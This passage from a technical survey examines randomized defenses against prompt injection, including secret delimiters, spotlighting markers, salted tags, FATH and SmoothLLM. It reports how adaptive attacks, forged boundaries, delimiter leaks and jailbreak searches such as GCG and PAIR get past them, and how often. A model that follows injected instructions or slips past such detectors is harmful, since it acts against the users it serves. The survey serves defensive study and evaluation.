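The success rate of one text that combines several techniques fell from 40% to 20%. With a margin of nine points, the two ranges wouldn't overlap, but the correct intervals, about 25–58% and 10–37%, do. Dorzhiev and Liu rightly describe this drop as only suggestive. The largest drop was from 87% to 13%, for a text that splits its instruction into pieces, and those ranges don't overlap with either margin.

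On the same texts, ProtectAI's classifier, a conventional detector, caught 14 of the 15 attacks, including M1, and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless inputs. Like the delimiters, it had the advantage that nobody had adapted the attacks to get past it.

### When the model repeats the delimiter

A delimiter is a secret that the application gives to a language model, which could reveal it in its output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* notes that in 2023 people extracted the whole system prompts of Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI. In Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, the system prompt includes the delimiters, so a leak of the whole prompt would reveal them.

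Dorzhiev and Liu found that one attack, which inserts imitation boundaries, got the model to repeat the real delimiter in 46.7% of runs with the old list but never with fresh delimiters. They attribute the difference to the fresh strings not matching any pattern in the attack. Another text asked for the delimiter, and the model repeated it every time in both modes. The first attack never redirected the model in either mode, so a model can leak its delimiter without being taken over.

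Fresh delimiters make a leaked string useless on later requests, but the experiments didn't measure this benefit because no attacker in them reused leaked delimiters. To stop the leak, Dorzhiev and Liu recommend checking each reply for strings that look like delimiters before showing it to the user. This check is easy because the application knows which strings it used for Dana's request.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) ran into the same problem. Its *Best practices to avoid prompt injection attacks* recommends "salted" tags, which add a random sequence to the labels that structure a prompt. The sequence stays the same for a session, and the prompt tells the model to follow only instructions inside tags that contain it. The developers noticed that when the model used tags in its answers, it included the sequence in those too. The user could then forge a tag, possibly with more success than with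 unsalted tags, because the prompt had told the model to trust that sequence.

This leak is worse than leaking the delimiter around an email, because someone who knows the salted tag can give their text the appearance of the developer's authority, rather than just fake the end of the email. AWS now advises putting all the instructions inside a single pair of tags that consist only of the random sequence. The developers found that this stopped the model from revealing the sequence, but they give no figures.

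### Random markers inside the text

In a long email, an injected instruction may be thousands of words from the nearest delimiter. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed placing markers throughout the text to identify the source of every part of the email.

The researchers tested their techniques on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 summarized the documents, a warning in the system prompt made almost no difference to the attack success rate, and delimiters cut it by about half, from around 60%. Replacing every space with a marker reduced it from about 50% to 3.1%. When the models answered questions about the documents, the rate with markers was 8% for GPT-3.5 and 1% for GPT-4. Encoding the whole text lowered GPT-3.5's rate further, to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions. The markers didn't lower GPT-3.5's scores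 on four standard language tests.

The marker in these experiments was an ordinary fixed character. Randomness enters only as advice for dealing with an attacker who has read the system prompt. Hines and colleagues suggest building a new marker before each call by drawing k characters from a set of N. There are N choices for each position, so there are

N × N × … × N = Nᵏ

possible markers, and an attacker has a 1/Nᵏ chance of guessing the right one. Five characters from a set of ten symbols give a chance of 1 in 100,000, and ten characters give 1 in 10 billion. They also suggest placing the markers at random points between tokens, since a rule that marks only the spaces can leave stretches of text unmarked.

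Like the 1/n in the formula for delimiters, the 1/Nᵏ figure is only the chance of imitating the marker, not the chance that the attack works. Hines and colleagues saw little difference between markers, which suggests that the protection comes from marking the text throughout and depends little on the choice of character. Their attacks were simple and did not try to copy the marker, so a random one would probably have produced similar results. Adaptive attackers have since defeated the technique.

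They recommend against using plain delimiters, which they tested only for comparison, because an attacker who learns the delimiters can easily write a text that includes them.

### Wrong guesses that still work

The argument for secret delimiters assumes that a forged boundary fails if it has the wrong string. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one behind Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, tested this incidentally while comparing its own defense with baselines. One baseline put a random string around the untrusted text. The paper's adaptive attack on it imitated the boundary with newly generated random strings, which would almost never match the real one.

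The ranges below cover three attacker goals: getting the model to repeat a web address, answer an unrelated question, or do a different classification task. Each goal had 100 examples.

| Defense and attack | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, general attack | 61–84% | 60–98% |
| Random delimiter, general attack | 29–76% | 62–93% |
| Random delimiter, forged boundary | 69–100% | 64–93% |
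| FATH, general attack | 0% | 0–4% |
| FATH, adaptive attack | 0% | 26–34% |

In the guessing formula, p was between 64% and 100%. A longer string couldn't have helped, because the attacks worked without the right one. The models were small or old, and the prompt told them where the text was but not to ignore instructions in it. The 2025 wording experiment suggests that such an instruction would have helped. Still, the attacks' success contradicts the idea that a model checks a delimiter as a parser would.

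FATH itself gives the secret a different job. It uses random tags to sort the model's output, in three steps:

1. The application generates five tags with a keyed hash function. Two of them mark the user's instruction and the external text. The other three are for parts of the answer: the model's reasoning, the response to the user, and anything else.
2. The prompt tells the model to respond to every instruction it finds, but to put only the response to the user inside the "authorized" tag. It includes worked examples.
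3. An ordinary program extracts the text inside the authorized tag and discards the rest.

Dana's assistant could answer an injected request in the supplier's email without harm, as long as it put the answer in the part of its output that the program throws away. The model therefore doesn't have to resist the instruction. *FATH* argues that this avoids a conflict between two commands, one telling the model to ignore the email's instructions and one telling it to ignore the developer's.

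The program's check is exact, but the model still decides what goes inside the authorized tag. The adaptive attack, which did not know the tag, tried to get the model to put the injected answer there. It failed on GPT-3.5 and succeeded about 30% of the time on Llama 3. On a separate benchmark of 510 attacks on assistants with tools, such as one that can unlock a door, FATH stopped every attack on both models.

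FATH also tests its defense with parts removed. On GPT-3.5, no adaptive attacks succeeded against the full system, but 6–18% succeeded without the tags and 34–56% succeeded without the rules for sorting answers.

In another test, an attacker with full access to Llama 3 used an automated search to find the most effective text. Because the tags change, the search tried each candidate against five sets of them. It succeeded 70% of the time with no defense and never against FATH. However, handwritten attacks on the same model succeeded 26–34% of the time in the table, so the search clearly hadn't found the best attack available. It also had a different and very narrow goal, which was to make the model print one word.

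FATH lowered the quality of answers when there was no attack. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the average fell from 7.94 to 6.91 on GPT-3.5 and from 8.31 to 6.73 on Llama 3. *FATH* suggests that the loss comes from filtering out the reasoning, which the scoring model may have rewarded. Developers also have to write a new version of the long prompt for each application.

### Random tags in products

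Amazon Bedrock gives developers access to language models, and its Guardrails feature filters their inputs and outputs. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains how developers can mark the parts of a prompt that the filter should examine by putting them inside a tag that ends in a suffix they choose. AWS recommends a new random suffix for every request, because a user who knows a fixed one can close the tag early and add malicious text after it.

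The suffix can have 1 to 20 letters and digits. Twenty random characters give about 119 bits of entropy, counting upper and lower case separately. The three letters in the documentation's example would give fewer than 18 bits, even if they were random.

This use of randomness is sounder than most because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Software finds the tags and passes their contents to the filter. A wrong suffix doesn't close the tag, however persuasive the surrounding text is, so an attacker has to guess the right one. But the tags only determine which text the filter inspects. If the filter misses an attack, the text still reaches the model.

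The tags can also leave malicious text unchecked because Guardrails, including its prompt attack filter, processes only what is inside them, according to AWS. The documentation gives search results from trusted sources as an example of text that may not need checking. A developer who treated Dana's inbox as such a source and tagged only her request would leave out the supplier's email, which is the only part a stranger wrote.

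Web browsing assistants often give the model a simplified page in which each button has an identifier, and the model names the identifier of the button to press. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* found that Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser numbered the elements in order, so an attacker could predict the number of a "Buy" button and get the assistant to press it. The same attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which used random identifiers. Here too the final check is exact, because ordinary software looks up the identifier and presses the matching button.

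The protection is narrower when the model has to interpret the data itself. The same researchers added random strings to field names in a simulated GPT-5.2 assistant that handled email, banking and other tasks. The success rate of 108 attacks fell from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a bank statement. When the user asked for a total, the model included the false payment even though its field names had the wrong string. The attacker didn't need to guess the right string because the task never required the model to look up a particular field.

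### Delimiters that attackers can't write

A delimiter doesn't have to be secret if attackers can't put it in the text. *StruQ* (2024) marks instructions and data with special tokens reserved in the model's vocabulary. Users can't produce these tokens by typing, and a filter removes imitations from the data. The delimiters are the same for every request. In tests with attacks that imitate the prompt's structure, every choice of special delimiter was secure as long as the filter was strong. But someone has to train the model to use the tokens, which a developer who rents a model from another company usually can't do.

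Developers can borrow part of the idea without training anything. Hines and colleagues suggest marking text with a character that the Unicode standard reserves for private use. The character shouldn't occur in a normal email, so the application can delete any copies before adding its own. Bedrock's newer Converse interface gives developers a separate field for each piece of text to be checked, so there is no tag to forge.

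Filtering works less well when the model responds to imperfect imitations of delimiters. To catch those, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* tested a filter that removed a wide range of brackets, quotation marks and similar characters from untrusted text. The filter cut the success rate of attacks on JSON records to at most 3%, but it also damaged web addresses and file names that the assistant needed. Accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%. Adding random strings to the field names stopped just as many attacks and kept accuracy between 74% and 84%, because it left the untrusted text unchanged.

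## Whether one attack works against every random version

An injected text that doesn't imitate the delimiter around an email may work whichever delimiter the application randomly chooses. The benefit of randomizing therefore depends on transfer, which is how well an attack built against one version of a system works against the others.

### The limits that transfer sets

Write s(d, a) for the probability that text a succeeds when the application draws version d, and x(d) for the probability of that draw. The text's per-attempt success probability is the weighted average

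P(a) = sum over d of x(d) · s(d, a).

An average can't be lower than its lowest term. Whatever probabilities the defender chooses, a text succeeds at least as often as it does against the version that resists it best. The attacker can pick the text for which this guaranteed rate is highest, which puts a floor under every mixture:

floor = max over a of min over d of s(d, a).

The defender can also give up on randomness and always use the strongest single version, so the best mixture never does worse than

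ceiling = min over d of max over a of s(d, a).

In the earlier example with two templates and two texts, the floor is 10%, the ceiling is 40%, and the best mixture lets through 31%. The third text, which succeeds 40% of the time against both templates, raises the floor to 40%. The floor then equals the ceiling, so mixing the templates doesn't help.

Neither formula contains the entropy of the draw. Adding a version lowers the floor only if the new version resists the texts that beat all the other versions.

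### Differential immunity

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applied moving target defense to image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category such as "seven" or "bus". An attack here is a small change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. The defender keeps several neural networks for the same task and picks one at random for each picture.

Ideally, each attack would work on only one of the networks. Sengupta and colleagues call this property differential immunity. Their measure of it uses the fooling rate e(n, u), the percentage of test pictures that network n misclassifies under attack u:

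δ = min over u of (highest e(n, u) − lowest e(n, u) + 1) ÷ (highest e(n, u) + 1),

where "highest" and "lowest" refer to the networks. If every attack fails completely on at least one network, δ is 1. If some attack fools every network every time, δ is 1/101, or about 0.01. The formula takes the minimum over attacks because one attack that transfers well can be enough to defeat the mixture.

They tested three networks with different designs on handwritten digits: a convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron and a hierarchical recurrent network. They built one attack for each network and tried it on all three.

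| Fooling rate | Attack on convolutional | Attack on perceptron | Attack on recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88.37% | 52.46% | 25.35% |
| Perceptron | 63.63% | 98.04% | 61.90% |
| Recurrent network | 64.28% | 75.92% | 90.35% |

The first attack transfers best. Its fooling rates run from 63.63% to 88.37%, so it contributes (88.37 − 63.63 + 1) ÷ (88.37 + 1), or 0.29. The other two attacks contribute 0.47 and 0.72, so δ is 0.29, the smallest of the three values.

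The best single network is the convolutional one, which an attacker can fool 88.4% of the time. The best mixture uses it 27.4% of the time, the perceptron 6.1% and the recurrent network 66.5%. Each of the three attacks then succeeds about 71% of the time, compared with about 76% when the networks are chosen equally often. No other choice of probabilities could have done much better, because the attack success rate cannot fall below 63.6%.

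Mixing six networks for photographs raised accuracy under attack to 42%, from 22% for the best single network. These are real gains against the attacks tested, but the defended systems still got most pictures wrong.

A careless mixture may be easier to attack than a single network. In a second test, on networks trained to resist attacks, the strongest attack succeeded about 23% of the time when the three networks were chosen equally often, compared with 20% against the convolutional network alone. The test of that attack used only 20 pictures, so the difference could easily be chance.

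δ works better as a warning sign than as an estimate of how much mixing helps. For example, an attack that fools five networks every time and the sixth never contributes a perfect 1, although a uniform mixture would fail five times out of six. A feeble attack that fools every network 5% of the time contributes only 0.17, although it hardly matters. The floor and the ceiling are more informative.

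All of these numbers are also limited because each attack in the table targets a single network. The attacker's options should include attacks built to work on all three networks at once, which could raise the floor.

### When a mixture beats every single classifier

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, asked whether randomizing can beat any single classifier, not just those on a given list. In their zero-sum game, the defender picks a binary classifier and the attacker can move each input a limited distance. The attacker also incurs a penalty, with weight λ between 0 and 1, for either each input moved or the distance moved.

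They proved that this game has no Nash equilibrium in fixed strategies. Every fixed classifier has a best attack, and some other classifier always does better against that attack. As a consequence, an attack designed to work against any classifier is always weaker than one tailored to a known classifier, which they call "no free lunch for transferable attacks". Their game therefore always has a gap between the floor and the ceiling.

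Their second theorem gives a way to improve on any classifier h₁:

1. Find the best attack on h₁.
2. Find the classifier h₂ that does best against that attack.
3. Use h₁ with some probability α and h₂ the rest of the time, where, if the penalty is for each input moved, α is below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ.

The mixture then has a lower risk than h₁ alone, even after the attacker adapts to it, because an attack that works on one of the two classifiers tends to fail on the other.

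Pinot and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram of points. Eight attacks succeed against the original classifier. Retraining it prevents five of them but makes four new ones possible, which leaves seven. Mixing the original half and half with a second classifier leaves two attacks that always work, and six old ones and three new ones that work half the time, so an average of 6.5 attacks succeed (2 + 3 + 1.5).

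The theorem depends on two conditions that may not hold for prompts. It needs a second classifier that resists attacks on the first, and a new delimiter doesn't necessarily provide one. It also needs attackers to face a substantial penalty, λ, for attacking. If λ is 0.01, the theorem covers only mixtures that use h₁ more than 99% of the time, so the defense rarely uses the second classifier. Sending Dana another email takes almost no effort or money, so a small λ is the natural assumption.

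Randomness is unnecessary in principle for tasks with two categories. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that for any random classifier on such a task, some fixed classifier does at least as well. When the random classifier picks among several classifiers at random, the fixed one can be a weighted vote among them.

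A yes-or-no decision, such as whether Dana's assistant should send a message, shows why. Suppose an attacker's best attack produces a yes with a share s of the templates, weighted by how often the application uses each one. If the application draws one template, the attack gets through with probability s. If it instead runs all the templates and sends the message only when the share of yes answers is above a threshold t, drawn at random between 0 and 1, the attack also gets through with probability s. The same holds for every other attack and every legitimate request, so drawing a template is equivalent to drawing a threshold. At least one fixed threshold must therefore do at least as well as the random thresholds do on average.

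This doesn't make voting the obvious choice for Dana's assistant, because voting runs the model once for each template, while random selection runs it only once. The proof also doesn't extend to tasks with more than two categories. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, constructed such tasks where randomizing significantly lowers the best achievable risk, and identified three conditions on the data that are necessary for randomizing to help. A written summary has far more than two possible values, so the theory doesn't rule out that random templates help there.

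When the defender is limited to a given list of classifiers, as in practice, the 2023 paper gives exact conditions under which a mixture beats the best single classifier on the list. The central quantity is the "matching penny gap", named after a game in which one player wins by matching the other's coin. The gap is positive where an attacker can fool individual classifiers near an input but can't fool all the vulnerable ones with the same change. With two such classifiers, the attacker has to guess which one the defender will draw. The gap is zero if one change fools both, because the attacker doesn't need to guess.

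### Attacks on the average

An attacker who can't see the draw can still look for the input with the highest average success over all draws. Researchers who study image classifiers call this approach expectation over transformation, and the quantity it maximizes is P(a). Evaluators need it because a search tuned to one draw can fail on the next and make a weak defense look strong. Pinot and colleagues used it to test their own mixture of two networks. The attacker in their model knows each network's probability, so they could calculate the average exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

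On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their mixture got 55% of pictures right under attack, compared with 42% for a single network trained to resist attacks. The mixture was slightly less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 80% compared with 83%.

The improvement disappeared under a stronger attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that the usual attack on the average can fail to find an effective change even when one exists, and designed an attack specifically for mixtures. They tested it on mixtures trained with Pinot and colleagues' method. With one type of network, the mixture's accuracy was 61.1% under the older attack, compared with 45.7% for a single network. The new attack reduced the mixture's accuracy to 40.7%.

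The mixture also did worse than the single network in tests with four other network types and on three other image datasets. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities, the best choice was always to use the first network. Both papers present adaptive tests as valuable, but the first test wasn't adaptive enough.

Another of their experiments shows that transfer tables can make a mixture look more robust than it is. Each of three networks, trained to have different weaknesses, got about 87% of pictures right under attacks built for the other two, but none under attacks built for itself. These figures suggest that an attack on one network would leave an equal mixture of the three with an accuracy of about 58%, the average of 0, 87 and 87. The attack designed for mixtures reduced it to 14.9%, so despite low transfer, the networks shared weaknesses that no attack on a single network had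 found.

This doesn't rule out useful mixtures. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Dbouk and Shanbhag later derived conditions under which mixtures help and proposed a better way to train them. They report that mixtures trained this way held up against strong attackers.

Mixtures seem to protect prompts less well than they protect images, because the attacker has more freedom. The image attacks can make only small changes to a picture, whereas someone writing to Dana can send any text. The more texts an attacker can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them works against every version.

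### Adaptive tests of spotlighting

Researchers have tested spotlighting, Hines and colleagues' technique for marking untrusted text, against adaptive attacks several times. Shi and colleagues tested it on a calendar assistant running Gemini 2.0. The attacker shared a calendar event containing injected text, and succeeded if the assistant wrote the user's passport number into an event the attacker could read.

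Three automated search methods developed the attack texts against the model, without spotlighting in the static test and with it on in the adaptive test. The figures are success rates for each method's best text on conversations that the search hadn't used.

| Search method | No defense | Spotlighting, static | Spotlighting, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor–Critic | 96.8% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
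| TAP | 100% | 75.2% | 82.2% |

Most of the strong protection that spotlighting showed in the static results for the first two methods disappeared once the search could adapt. Spotlighting still lowered the success rates by 14 to 34 percentage points compared with no defense.

Nasr and colleagues found an even larger difference on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for assistants that use tools. Against spotlighting, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The search did equally well against "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In a competition with over 500 participants, people also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

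Neither test directly shows whether a fresh random marker would help. Shi and colleagues describe inserting a special control token every eight characters, and Nasr and colleagues describe special delimiter tokens, but neither group describes drawing a new marker for each request. An adaptive search against a fixed marker can adjust its text to that marker, so the text might succeed less often when the marker changes. An evaluator could measure this drop by rerunning the successful texts with random markers.

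The loss should be small for two reasons. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without defenses of this kind, which suggests that the attacks didn't rely on the marker. Shi and colleagues found that spotlighting works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text, which makes the model less likely to treat it as instructions. Any marker that breaks up the words in the same places should have a similar effect, whether or not the attacker knows the marker.

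This second finding suggests a use for randomness. If the protection comes from where the marker splits words, changing its positions on each request would change the tokens in ways the attacker can't predict. Hines and colleagues recommended random positions, but these tests didn't include them. Shi and colleagues expect spotlighting to work poorly in languages such as Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word, and moving the markers might not help there either.

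Spotlighting's results also vary a lot between models. In static tests with an email assistant, Shi and colleagues found that it reduced attack success rates to between 0% and 3% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and to between 3.4% and 33.4% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of the apparent protection on Flash came from empty responses, which made up 67.8% of the model's responses in the Actor–Critic test.

### When an adaptive search fails

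Shi and colleagues tested eight defenses with three search methods each. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 cases and worse in the other eight, even though an attacker who knows about a defense can always reuse the static attack's text. The researchers suspect that some defenses make the search's feedback noisy or misleading while leaving the model vulnerable.

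Randomized defenses add noise by design, which makes it harder to search for attacks. An attack text may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next only because the random draw changed, so a search that judges each text by a single attempt can discard effective ones. A low success rate in an adaptive test could therefore be due to a poor search rather than a good defense. Evaluators should also try texts developed against an undefended model and against versions of the defense where the draw stays fixed.

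A search can cope with some randomness by scoring each text on several cases. Shi and colleagues do this because their attacker doesn't know the user's conversation or passport number, so each step of their search tests a text on 25 to 50 conversations. In every setting they tried against the undefended model, at least one search method found a text that worked on more than 70% of new conversations. An unknown delimiter would be one more detail that varies from case to case. It may be harder to work around, because the prompt tells the model what the delimiter means, but a search doesn't need to know the delimiter to look for a text that works without it.

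### Moving to another model

A new model is a bigger change than a new delimiter, so it should reduce transfer more. Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but 18% on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on examples of such attacks.

Old attacks mostly stopped working against Gemini 2.5, but the researchers were able to develop new ones that succeeded. The best new attack in the calendar test succeeded 94.6% of the time, and the best in the email test succeeded 53.6% of the time. The failure of old attacks is therefore weaker evidence for switching models than it seems on its own.

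The tests don't show how often a single text works on both models, which is what matters for an application that switches between them at random. If an attack on Gemini 2.5 also works on Gemini 2.0, the attacker can target the newer model and ignore the switching. Since Gemini 2.0 had no special training against these attacks, the transfer rate in that direction could easily be higher than 18%. The experiment with three image networks also suggests that a text developed against both models might work more often than the transfer figures predict.

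### Defenses with something hidden

The adaptive attacks that come closest to testing a secret were run against two defenses that detect injections. DataSentinel, which Yupei Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a separate model a secret string and instructions to repeat it while ignoring the text being checked. If the model fails to repeat the string, the text has probably distracted it, and the application treats the text as an injection.

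Liu and colleagues trained this detector as a minimax game. One part of the training searches for injected texts that escape detection, and the other adjusts the detector to catch them. This is the same leader–follower structure as before, with the detector trained against the attacker's best response. But the training can prepare the detector only for the responses its search finds.

DataSentinel is one of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. To get past it, an attacker needs a text that misleads the assistant but still lets the detector repeat its secret string. The string doesn't need to leak, and guessing it wouldn't help, so a longer or more frequently changed string would have the same weakness.

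MELON, by Kaijie Zhu and colleagues, adds a hidden second run of the assistant in which the application replaces the user's request with a neutral task. If the assistant still tries to take the same action, the instruction probably came from the untrusted text. If Dana's assistant writes to the warehouse in both runs, it is acting on the email rather than her request.

Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defense and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded, and the benefit disappears once an attacker learns how the defense works.

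These results are only indirect evidence about random delimiters, because MELON's secret is its design, which stays the same across requests, while an application can replace the secret string in a randomized prompt every time. A direct test would compare adaptive attackers who know the current string with adaptive attackers who know only the probabilities of the possible strings, using the same model and the same number of attempts. The earlier tests of random field names come closest to this, and in those tests, how much it helped to know the string depended on the attack.

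### A contest with known defenses

LLMail-Inject, a public contest, resembles Dana's situation more closely than most laboratory tests do. Its 839 participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it take an action its user hadn't requested. They submitted more than 200,000 different attacks. The participants knew the defenses they faced, and the organizers strengthened those defenses between phases.

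The contest was therefore a leader–follower game in which the leader could move again after seeing the attacks. Many real products improve this way, and it is a form of moving defense, but the organizers changed the defenses in response to what they had learned, not at random. Any difference between the phases could come from the stronger defenses, from what the participants had learned or from changes in who took part. The contest doesn't show how the same defense would perform with and without a new random draw for each request.

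The submissions are still useful for measuring transfer. A researcher could run the texts that succeeded in one phase against the defenses in the next, or against many random versions of one defense. Texts that people wrote to attack a known defense are a much better starting point than attacks that predate it.

### The defenders' reply

A developer could object that these attackers had advantages that real ones lack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers large computing resources to learn whether a defense can be broken, not how difficult it is to break. Some of their tests also give the attacker access to the model's internals or token probabilities. Participants in LLMail-Inject received feedback on their submissions, whereas a stranger who writes to Dana usually hears nothing.

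Shi and colleagues also tested the model directly, with no limit on the number of requests and no monitoring for suspicious activity. They note that Google's products have further protections that affect how often attacks succeed in practice, so the 82% success rate in their test doesn't mean that 82% of malicious calendar invitations would work on real users.

The objection is strongest for one-off attacks on a system that the attacker can't study. It is weaker for a commercial assistant, which the attacker can study from a personal account. Attackers also didn't need access to token probabilities. TAP, the only method in the table that uses just the model's output, did about as well against spotlighting as the best of the others. For the undefended model, Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful text at less than $10.

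Randomness may still make attacks take more work to prepare, since an attacker has to test each text against more versions of the defense to estimate its average success. That would help even if a determined attacker eventually succeeds. But these studies measure how well attacks work after a search, and don't compare the effort needed to attack fixed and random versions of the same defense.

Defenders also reply that no single layer has to be perfect. Shi and colleagues tested a fixed warning that told the model, after it had read the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. The best adaptive attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. Each figure comes from a separate search for attacks, so the drop from 10.8% to 6.2% could partly reflect luck.

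The warning did much better than spotlighting, although its wording never changed. It had an advantage because it addressed the exact harm in the test, and Shi and colleagues say that it probably overfits to their simple setting. An assistant sometimes has to share private information with someone the user trusts. Even so, a developer with limited time may gain more from finding a better fixed instruction than from randomizing a weak one.

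### Checks outside the model

Another approach is to prevent harm even when the attacker misleads the model. If ordinary software blocks an action regardless of the model's output, s(d, a) is zero for every text and every draw. The floor and the ceiling are then both zero for that action, so randomness cannot improve on them.

One example is the output filter, the only defense that held up in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, although blocking known secrets is easier than judging what Dana wants. The filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts, but leaks may still be possible. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the result would put their success rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, but that limit wouldn't apply to a different kind of attack.

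For actions that depend on the user's wishes, a useful compromise is a check that never sees the untrusted text. Shi and colleagues gave a separate model only the user's request and the assistant's proposed action, and asked it whether the action was plausible. If Dana asks for a summary and the assistant tries to send an email, the mismatch is obvious without reading the supplier's text. Adaptive attacks using the three search methods succeeded 0%, 0.4% and 3.0% of the time, the best overall result among the eight defenses.

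This check works without a random secret because it removes most of the attacker's influence. The proposed action may still contain words the attacker chose, which could mislead the checking model. Removing or rewriting those words before the check would reduce the risk.

An injected action is harder to catch when it resembles what the user wanted. If Dana asks the assistant to forward this month's invoices to her accountant, and an attacker's email gives a different address for the accountant, forwarding the invoices still looks plausible. The checking model would need the correct address, which ordinary software can store and compare exactly. Shi and colleagues also didn't measure how often the check blocks legitimate actions that look unrelated to the request.

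CaMeL, a 2025 system that Shi and colleagues recommend combining with better-trained models, treats the language model as an untrusted component and makes the surrounding software responsible for security. This can protect against attacks that work on every version of a prompt, but developers have to state in advance which actions are allowed with which data. A random delimiter needs no such rules, so it is much easier to add to an existing assistant.

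## Paraphrasing and random changes to the untrusted text

Some defenses change the untrusted text before the model reads it, whereas a random delimiter leaves it unchanged. An application can replace some of the characters in the supplier's email at random, split its words into different tokens, or have a second model paraphrase it. An attack that depends on an exact string may then fail because the string never reaches the model.

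This can work without a secret, because changing the text is enough to break such an attack. Even a fixed rewriting rule would work, at least until an attacker learned it and allowed for it. Randomness makes that preparation harder.

Much of the early research on these defenses concerned jailbreaks, particularly GCG. This automated search finds strings that look meaningless to people but make a model answer a harmful request when placed next to the request.

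### Random characters and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that GCG's strings are fragile, so that changing a small share of the characters usually stops them from working. Their defense has four steps:

1. The application makes N copies of the prompt and changes a random q% of the characters in each.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A separate test, such as a search for typical phrases of refusal, decides whether each answer is a jailbreak.
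4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the application returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the safe answers.

The smallest version uses two copies. When Robey and colleagues replaced 10% of the characters in each copy with random ones, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2, both small open models. An even split counts as safe, so the attack has to succeed on both copies. If it succeeds on each copy independently with probability r, it beats the vote with probability r². On that assumption, the random characters cut the success rate on Vicuna from 98% to about 37%, and the vote cut it further to 13.9%.

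For any number of copies, let α be the probability that the changes stop the attack on one copy. The defense works if at least half of the copies are safe, which has probability

sum over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With two copies this is 2α(1 − α) + α², or 1 − (1 − α)², as in the example.

The vote amplifies whatever happens on most copies. The next table applies the formula to attacks of different strengths.

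| Attack's success rate on one altered copy | With two copies | With ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 37% | 14% | 12% |
| 70% | 49% | 85% |

Ten copies almost eliminate a fragile attack, but they make a robust one more likely to succeed than a single altered copy would.

### What the guarantee assumes

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning it fails if at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. They then work out how many of the random changes are likely to land in the string, and how many of those replace a character with a different one.

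Their average prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, including the 96-character attack string, and they drew replacements from a set of 100 characters. Changing 5% of the prompt alters eight characters. Their formula then gives these results for the three values of k they considered.

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | Copies on which it fails | Chance that a vote of ten blocks it |
|---|---|---|
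| 2 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% |
| 8 | 1% | Almost zero |

If an attack string still works after the random changes, the defender can change more characters, but changing too many makes the prompt incomprehensible. With 20% of the characters changed, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols.

The guarantee covers only attack strings that fail when a few characters change, and attackers can use other kinds. Language models can read a sentence with a few wrong letters, so an attack written in ordinary language can still work after the changes. Robey and colleagues also tested PAIR, which writes attacks of this kind. With ten copies and 5% of characters changed, PAIR's average success rate over four models fell from 53% to 21%, while GCG's fell from 24% to under 1%. On Vicuna, PAIR still succeeded 47% of the time.

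They tried an adaptive attack by simplifying the defense enough for GCG to optimize against it. The resulting strings were no more effective than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence of security, because GCG tends to produce the fragile strings that the defense was built to stop.

The vote is also hard to apply to Dana's assistant, because step 3 needs a test for whether an attack succeeded. A jailbreak produces harmful content, but a successful injection may produce a polite email to the warehouse that is harmful only because Dana didn't ask for it. A developer with a reliable test for unrequested emails could apply it to a single answer and block the email, without any copies or votes.

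### Splitting words differently

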